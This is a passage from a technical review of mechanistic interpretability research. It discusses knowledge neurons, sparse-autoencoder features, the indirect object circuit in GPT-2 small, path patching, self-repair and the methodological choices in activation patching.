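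- **Synonyms.** After an edit that changed a philosopher's field to linguistics, the model should call that person a linguist. This test used 568 facts. In a separate example, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

Edits to grammar were just as narrow. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", the model also used "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" after "The pilots near the dancers".

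Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. In their view, knowing a fact includes accepting it when it is reversed or stated with synonyms.

The symmetry test is weak evidence for this conclusion. The edit does not remove Rome from Italy, so "Italy" is still a correct answer afterward. The failure also follows from how ROME works, because the edit responds to the activations produced by "Canada", while the reversed prompt starts with "Rome". An MLP layer could store the two directions of a fact as separate pairs, in which case ROME would change only one of them.

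The synonym test is stronger. If a model treats someone as a linguist only when the prompt asks for a field of work, the edit has changed a link to the word "linguistics" more than a belief about the person. But this shows what ROME adds to the model, not how the model stored the original fact. The unedited model gives "dentist" for both "toothache" and "tooth pain", so it either stores several associations or maps both terms to the same meaning, and the failed edits don't show which.

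The small effect of suppressing two neurons is similarly limited evidence. It shows that those neurons do not determine the model's answer by themselves, but it cannot show that the remaining information lies outside the MLP layers, since BERT-base has 36,862 other MLP neurons. A lookup spread over several MLP layers, like the one for athletes in Pythia, would also still work after a few neurons were removed.

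Niu and colleagues therefore make a good case that knowledge neurons are not specific to facts and that successful edits can be shallow. Their broader claim about what MLP layers store goes beyond this evidence and depends partly on how strictly one defines "knowledge". They recommend studying whole circuits, including attention, rather than MLP weights alone.

### Features instead of neurons

Knowledge attribution assumes that a single neuron is a meaningful unit. By 2023 many researchers doubted this, because neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and proposed using features from a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it reproduces the activations it receives.

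Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared such features with knowledge neurons in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in *The Knowledge Microscope*. Ablating features from the residual stream after the MLP layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as ablating neurons. One strongly active feature had about three times the effect of one neuron.

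The researchers also asked another language model to predict each unit's activations from a description. The predictions correlated with the actual activations at about 0.6 for features and about 0.15 for neurons. The researchers then varied the share of inputs that concerned five chosen relations. The features for those relations were nearly inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose, while the neurons were active at every share and changed little.

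Some of the features' advantage in the ablation test comes from their location. The residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so removing a feature from it can remove more information than silencing a neuron. Features from the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, and their effect was only about 10% smaller. Ablating a feature also replaces the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Unless the probability before ablation included the same reconstruction errors, they could account for part of the drop.

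Chen and colleagues then taught the models 1,500 invented private facts and tried to erase them. After feature-based edits, the models failed on about 80% of the original questions and 70% of the reworded ones, compared with 65% and 25% after neuron-based edits. They still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after feature-based edits, compared with 20% after neuron-based edits. But the feature method sets selected weights to zero, while the neuron method removes a neuron's entire output, so the test varies the editing method as well as the unit.

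### New evidence for neurons

In late 2026, several studies argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), separates the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called "neuron poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

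Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the change to better tools and newer models. One neuron in the essay began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". To someone who saw only the first and last, it would seem to have two unrelated jobs. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

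The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron.

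In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

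Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about interpretability, starting from the key-value formula above.

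*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This may explain part of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, whose interpretability score measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations but doesn't take its output into account.

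In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits the BERT results, in which suppressing about four neurons left most of the answer's probability intact. Their finding supports scoring individual neurons, as Dai and colleagues did, but not tuning the thresholds until only two to five remain.

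## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small (2022): patching the paths between heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the connections between attention heads, which scores for single components do not show. They found a circuit of 26 heads for one grammatical task in GPT-2 small.

### The task

The model has to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", which occurs twice. The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order in the first clause. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher on average than its logit for the repeated name, and it was higher on 99.3% of the prompts. The model gave the right name an average probability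 of 49%.

Three steps are enough to solve the task, and Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit carries them out:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Their corrupted prompts keep the grammar of the originals but use three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so there is no single right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. An average over the original prompts would have preserved some of the information the task requires, because those prompts all repeat a name.

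### Path patching step by step

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and another 1 by helping head B attend to the right word. Patching A's whole output removes all 3 and cannot separate the two effects. Path patching changes only what a sender, such as A, passes to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its output from the original prompt, and let the MLP layers compute as usual.
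3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run. Since the other heads are frozen, this input can have changed only through what the sender passes on directly or by way of MLP layers.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender's original output. Replace only the receiver's input with the saved value, and let everything after it compute as usual. The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of the connection.

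The receiver's input can be the queries, keys or values of a group of heads, or the final residual stream. Patching the path to the final residual stream measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. In the example, patching the path from A to the logits lowers the logit difference by 2, and patching the path from A to B lowers it by 1.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first testing the path from every head to them. They used the heads with the largest effects as the receivers in the next search, and repeated this until they reached the heads that detect the repeated name. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, but notes that it only identifies which heads are important. Wang and colleagues also needed attention patterns, weights and further patching to work out what each group of heads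 does.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths through a network. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a residual stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path, so each path can have its own copy:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

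To test whether f₁ needs the output of f₀, a researcher sets x₃ to a different input and leaves the other three copies alone. A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter, with the score:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the unlisted paths get a different input) / (average change when all paths do)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads this way in a two-layer model. In that account, a previous-token head supplies the keys, while queries and values come straight from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths on which first-layer heads process a token before the induction head reads it raised the proportion to 48.6%. The measure is strict because errors in opposite directions on different tokens do not cancel.

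### The seven groups of heads

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. The positions refer to the prompt about Mary and John.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" |
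| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

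**Name movers.** Patching the paths from these three heads to the logits caused the largest drops. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on the right name. The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To check the weights, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer by a head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

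**Negative name movers.** Patching the paths from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the logits raised the logit difference. When the sign of their output was reversed, these heads passed the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

**S-inhibition heads.** Wang and colleagues next searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John". They could pass on which name it is (a token signal) or where it occurred before (a position signal). To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, using random new names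 in the same arrangement preserves only the position signal, while exchanging "Mary" and the first "John" inverts it. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| Token signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The six logit differences are approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the token signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since taking the outputs from prompts with longer openings left the logit difference unchanged.

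**Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.** The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Patching the paths to their values revealed four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it. When the researchers patched these earlier heads' outputs with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

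Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens. An induction head normally raises the logit of the word it attends to, but here its output points to the earlier "John". Patching the paths to the induction heads' keys then identified the previous-token heads.

The evidence is weaker for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which affect the S-inhibition heads' keys and have blurrier attention patterns. Wang and colleagues also did not have time to check the early heads' weights the way Elhage and colleagues had for induction heads.

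The circuit contains no MLP layers, because the researchers left them intact throughout the search. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP layer had little effect, but ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how heads move information between positions but leaves out MLP processing that the model also needs.

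The researchers also tested the proposed algorithm without patching. If the model suppresses repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

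*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that the algorithm does not determine which name to suppress when both occur twice. GPT-2 small still chose the right name more than three quarters of the time, so it must also use something that the algorithm omits.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K a set of heads in C. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, and C∖K means C without K.

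| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every K in C |
| Minimality | For every head v in C, some K makes \|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)\| large |

**Faithfulness.** The circuit's performance was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the model's performance. It uses each head only at certain positions, for a total of 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads and the three with blurry attention patterns, had a gap of only 0.1, so it would be the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone.

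The completeness test can show that a circuit is missing parts even when it is perfectly faithful. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task, and C is only one of them. If K is all of C, then C∖K does nothing while M∖K still works. The 13-head circuit failed the test when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. The 26-head circuit passed in those cases but failed when they searched greedily for the K that gave the largest gap between C∖K and M∖K. The gaps reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what was missing.

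**Minimality.** For each head in the circuit, there was a set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, 3.56. The effect was largest for duplicate-token head 0.1. Removing the other two duplicate-token heads left a logit difference of 1.90, and removing head 0.1 as well lowered it to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the original value. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41.

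Minimality is a lenient test because a head needs only one favourable K to pass, and a change in the score in either direction counts. For example, removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Backup heads

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three in the full model, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads had taken over. They used the name "backup name movers" for the eight strongest that were not already in another group, with an effect of 2% as an arbitrary cutoff. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to raise it.

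The name movers have the largest direct effects in the intact model, yet ablation alone would make them look almost unimportant. Ablation measures how well the model performs without a component, so it can greatly understate what the component normally contributes.

Patching one head at a time can hide backup heads too. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues explain this by comparing noising and denoising:

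interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction shows how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For backup name movers it is negative, so noising makes them look unimportant. Denoising underrates duplicate-token and previous-token heads, giving them scores near zero, because they matter only when other heads are also working. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when they used three unrelated names.

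In the same study, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. The other 118 heads therefore seem to push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

### How common and how complete self-repair is

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations with ones from other prompts, and compared the effect of each ablation with the layer's direct effect on the logit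 of the model's top answer.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after the researchers ablated attention layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

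Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, and for some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

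They identified two causes:

- **Layer normalisation.** The model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the other components shortens the stream, so the normalisation amplifies what remains. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, this made up for roughly 30% of the effect.
- **Neurons that normally oppose the head.** Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair on a given token, but they differed from token to token.

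The first cause does not involve a reserve system. Even the name "backup" may be misleading, since Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copy names in other text with no ablation. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads also started copying names. One explanation is that the name movers' output normally stops later heads from copying names too. Induction and previous-token heads did not seem to have replacements of this kind, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

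Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does: later components always oppose the ablated one, and ablation only releases this opposition. In GPT-2 small, they moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from their original activations (λ = 1) to those from a prompt with the two names exchanged (λ = −1). They then fitted a line to each later head's contribution to the logit difference:

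E(λ) = own contribution + γλ

Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 fitted this pattern, all with a negative γ. The negative name mover 10.7 had a γ of −0.89, and the next largest in magnitude was −0.13. Cancelling the name movers' signal (λ = 0) therefore raises the contribution of 10.7 by about 0.89, far more than it raises the contribution of any backup head.

The result is good evidence that much of the compensation comes from head 10.7 reducing the logit difference less. It is less convincing for the backup heads, because several of them already raised the logit difference slightly in the intact model, and a straight line would also fit a head that gradually contributes more as the name movers contribute less.

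### Experiments that account for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or freezing layer normalisation during the ablation. They also suggest using path patching instead of replacing a component's whole output. They argue that circuit analysis still works when repair is partial, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that even a much reduced effect stands out. However, complete repair can hide an important head.

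Another approach is to ablate the known heads first and then search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general score:

growth = effect of ablating a head after the known heads are removed − effect of ablating it in the intact model

On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. The growth score ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the growth score's figure fell to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage was done.

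The selected heads match the documented list partly because Wang and colleagues had found those heads in much the same way. Two other tests are more independent. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the selected heads at their original outputs, and performance dropped sharply. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, circuits completed with heads chosen by their score did better than circuits completed with random heads. A researcher using the method still has to know the main heads in advance.

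### The same task in other models

Studies from 2026 suggest that the particular heads involved depend more on the individual trained model than on the task. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. They copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from one run into the other, and looked for the smallest set that made the model switch to the other answer more than 90% of the time. That set had three heads in GPT-2 small, and two in each of five models with the same architecture trained from different random starting points.

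Ten training runs of Pythia-160m varied more, although all reached 91 to 99% accuracy. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five heads. The heads can also change during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 on, while the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

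Models also differ in how they divide the work between groups of heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three models of the 1-billion-parameter class. In one, ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, while ablating the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7. Those heads still mattered, because together with the model's S-inhibition heads they formed a second route to the answer. OLMo 1B relied mainly on S-inhibition heads. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, ablating the S-inhibition heads rarely changed the top answer but greatly reduced its lead over the wrong name, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the effect.

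The similarities between these models may be easier to see by comparing token positions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small subspaces of the activations that carry the answer in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. It examined the second occurrence of the repeated name and the last token, the two positions where most heads in the original circuit are active. In five of the six models, removing the smallest such subspace at only one position left performance well above chance, but removing the subspaces at both positions brought it close to chance. In GPT-2 small, removing only the subspace at the repeated name brought performance close to chance.

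## Repeating the experiments with other corruptions, metrics and subspaces

The original studies of factual recall and indirect objects each used one main kind of corruption and one main metric. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda repeated both experiments with other corruptions and metrics and found that different components appeared important. That year, another group showed that patching part of an activation can change the answer even in a layer that the model hardly uses for the task.

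### Random noise or another real token

To study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers. They corrupted each prompt once by adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and once by swapping in the subject of the paired prompt. They then restored the clean MLP activations at the subject's last token, five layers at a time.

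The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but hardly any peak there when a real subject was swapped in, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

Noise sometimes gives the flatter peak. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, swapping in other numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. Peak heights therefore can't be compared between studies that use different corruptions.

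For indirect objects, they used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Then they restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads from each known group they detected over 500 prompts.

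| Corruption and metric | Name mover | Negative name mover | S-inhibition | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads to find | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Real token, probability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Real token, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

No combination of corruption and metric found more than 8 of the 13 heads. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first clause instead of the second "John", almost every combination found all three name movers. Changing those two names traces where the model processes their identity, while replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps the same two names in the prompt and so traces where the model processes which one is repeated.

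### Why noise may mislead

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because it never saw such inputs in training. One sign of this is the behavior of head 10 in layer 0. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and helps with the task. With noise, its score was negative under both probability and KL divergence (a metric defined below), as if it made the model worse. Because it is in layer 0, the head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

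The name movers' attention also differed between the two corruptions. On clean prompts, they put 58% of their attention on the right name. After the swap to a real token, they attended to the new right name in the same way. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. This split alone is weak evidence, because heads might divide their attention this way merely because they lacked information about which name was repeated.

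A more informative test is to restore the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. This gave a recovery of 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention also returned almost to normal after the swap, but not after noise. The noise must therefore affect the answer through routes that these heads do not control. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They recommend corrupting prompts with real tokens whenever possible, and using noise only when no similar token exists or the prompts cannot be made the same length.

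### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The choice of metric affected which token positions seemed to matter for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP layers at the subject's last token and divided the total by the effects at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real token | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

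With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token. Meng and colleagues had measured probability instead, so part of the last token's prominence in their results comes from their choice of metric.

Probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as head 10 in layer 11, a negative name mover. After the swap to a real token, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detecting a negative effect was a drop of 0.027, and the head lowered the probability by 0.022, so it went undetected. With noise, the probability started at 0.13, which was high enough for the head's effect to be detected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005. Probability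 then detected neither negative name mover, while the logit difference still detected both.

A metric that divides by a small probability has the opposite problem. An earlier study of arithmetic by Stolfo and colleagues measured relative changes in probability and found a very sharp peak in GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak and attributed it largely to the division. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as a 1,000% increase, while the same rise from 0.1 to 0.11 counts as 10%.

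The KL divergence compares the whole output with that of the clean run:

KL = sum over all tokens of P(clean) × ln(P(clean) / P(patched))

The KL divergence between two outputs is 0 when they are identical. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits, but they generally prefer the logit difference and advise against using probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence penalises every departure from the clean output, so a circuit cannot score better by leaving out negative heads. However, it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

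They illustrate the differences between metrics with one Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the right answer showed the decisive change around layer 15. The probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. They advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the patched runs are done.

### Windows of layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together because single layers had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, as in the original experiment, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks of the summed effects.

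They suggest this happens because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing through the MLP layers inside it, and because several layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone.

Measuring effects in probability can produce such a gap even if the layers do not interact. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 8% in the corrupted run, and restoring any one of five layers multiplies its odds by 1.5. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 3.5 percentage points, so the five separate effects add up to 17.7 points. Restoring all five together raises it by 31.8 points, which is 1.8 times as much. The use of probability cannot fully explain the gap, because joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the summed single-layer effects across the various corruptions, metrics and window sizes. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting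 with single layers and using windows only if the single effects are small.

### Two logic gates

Zhang and Nanda only used denoising. Noising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed a third, which they call an AND gate if it needs both inputs and an OR gate if it needs only one. In the table, 1 stands for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one.

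| Run | A | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted (noising) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A restored (denoising) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each gate, the two middle rows have the same output. The methods give different results because noising compares that output with the clean run's output, while denoising compares it with the corrupted run's. Noising A therefore has an effect only in the AND gate, and denoising A has one only in the OR gate.

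Heads that depend on one another behave like an AND gate. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring one of the two words is not enough to restore the prediction. Backup heads are closer to an OR gate, but they usually replace only part of the lost effect.

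Even noising and denoising together can miss an interaction if researchers patch one component at a time. Suppose A feeds B, B normally equals 2A, and both are 0 in the clean run. Setting A to 1 makes B equal 2, while setting B to 3 leaves A at 0. The expression A × (B − 2A) is zero in both cases, so researchers can't tell from either experiment whether the output depends on it. Setting A to 1 and B to 3 together makes the expression equal 1.

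Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined this problem in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They estimated the corresponding expression for 185 combinations of two sites and a random seed. In 171 of them, the expression's average square was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one at a time. Single patches could still detect the interaction in these models, but only weakly.

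Kadu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a name mover head changes when an earlier S-inhibition head changes. They altered the S-inhibition head, then measured the name mover's effect by comparing a run with the name mover fixed at its clean output to one with it fixed at a replacement. In the median run, altering the earlier head changed the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts also met their criteria in all eight templates. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. At least for this connection, the effect measured by patching the name mover alone seems to hold when the S-inhibition head also changes.

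### Patching one direction inside an activation

A component's activation can carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers also patch single directions within it. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch replaces only the part of the base run's activation that lies along v:

patched = base + ((source − base) · v) v

The new value comes from the source run. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the output in a desired way when patched.

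*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can affect the output through a part of the model that is normally inactive. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is −1 in the base run and +1 in the source run, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is 0 in both runs.

1. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0).
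2. The diagonal direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot product of the difference with v is 2/√2 = √2.
3. The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Patching either coordinate alone or the whole activation has no effect. The diagonal patch uses the variation in the first coordinate to switch on the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant.

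MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix of an MLP layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the indirect object task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each patch moved the model towards the wrong name on prompts with new names and wording.

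| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
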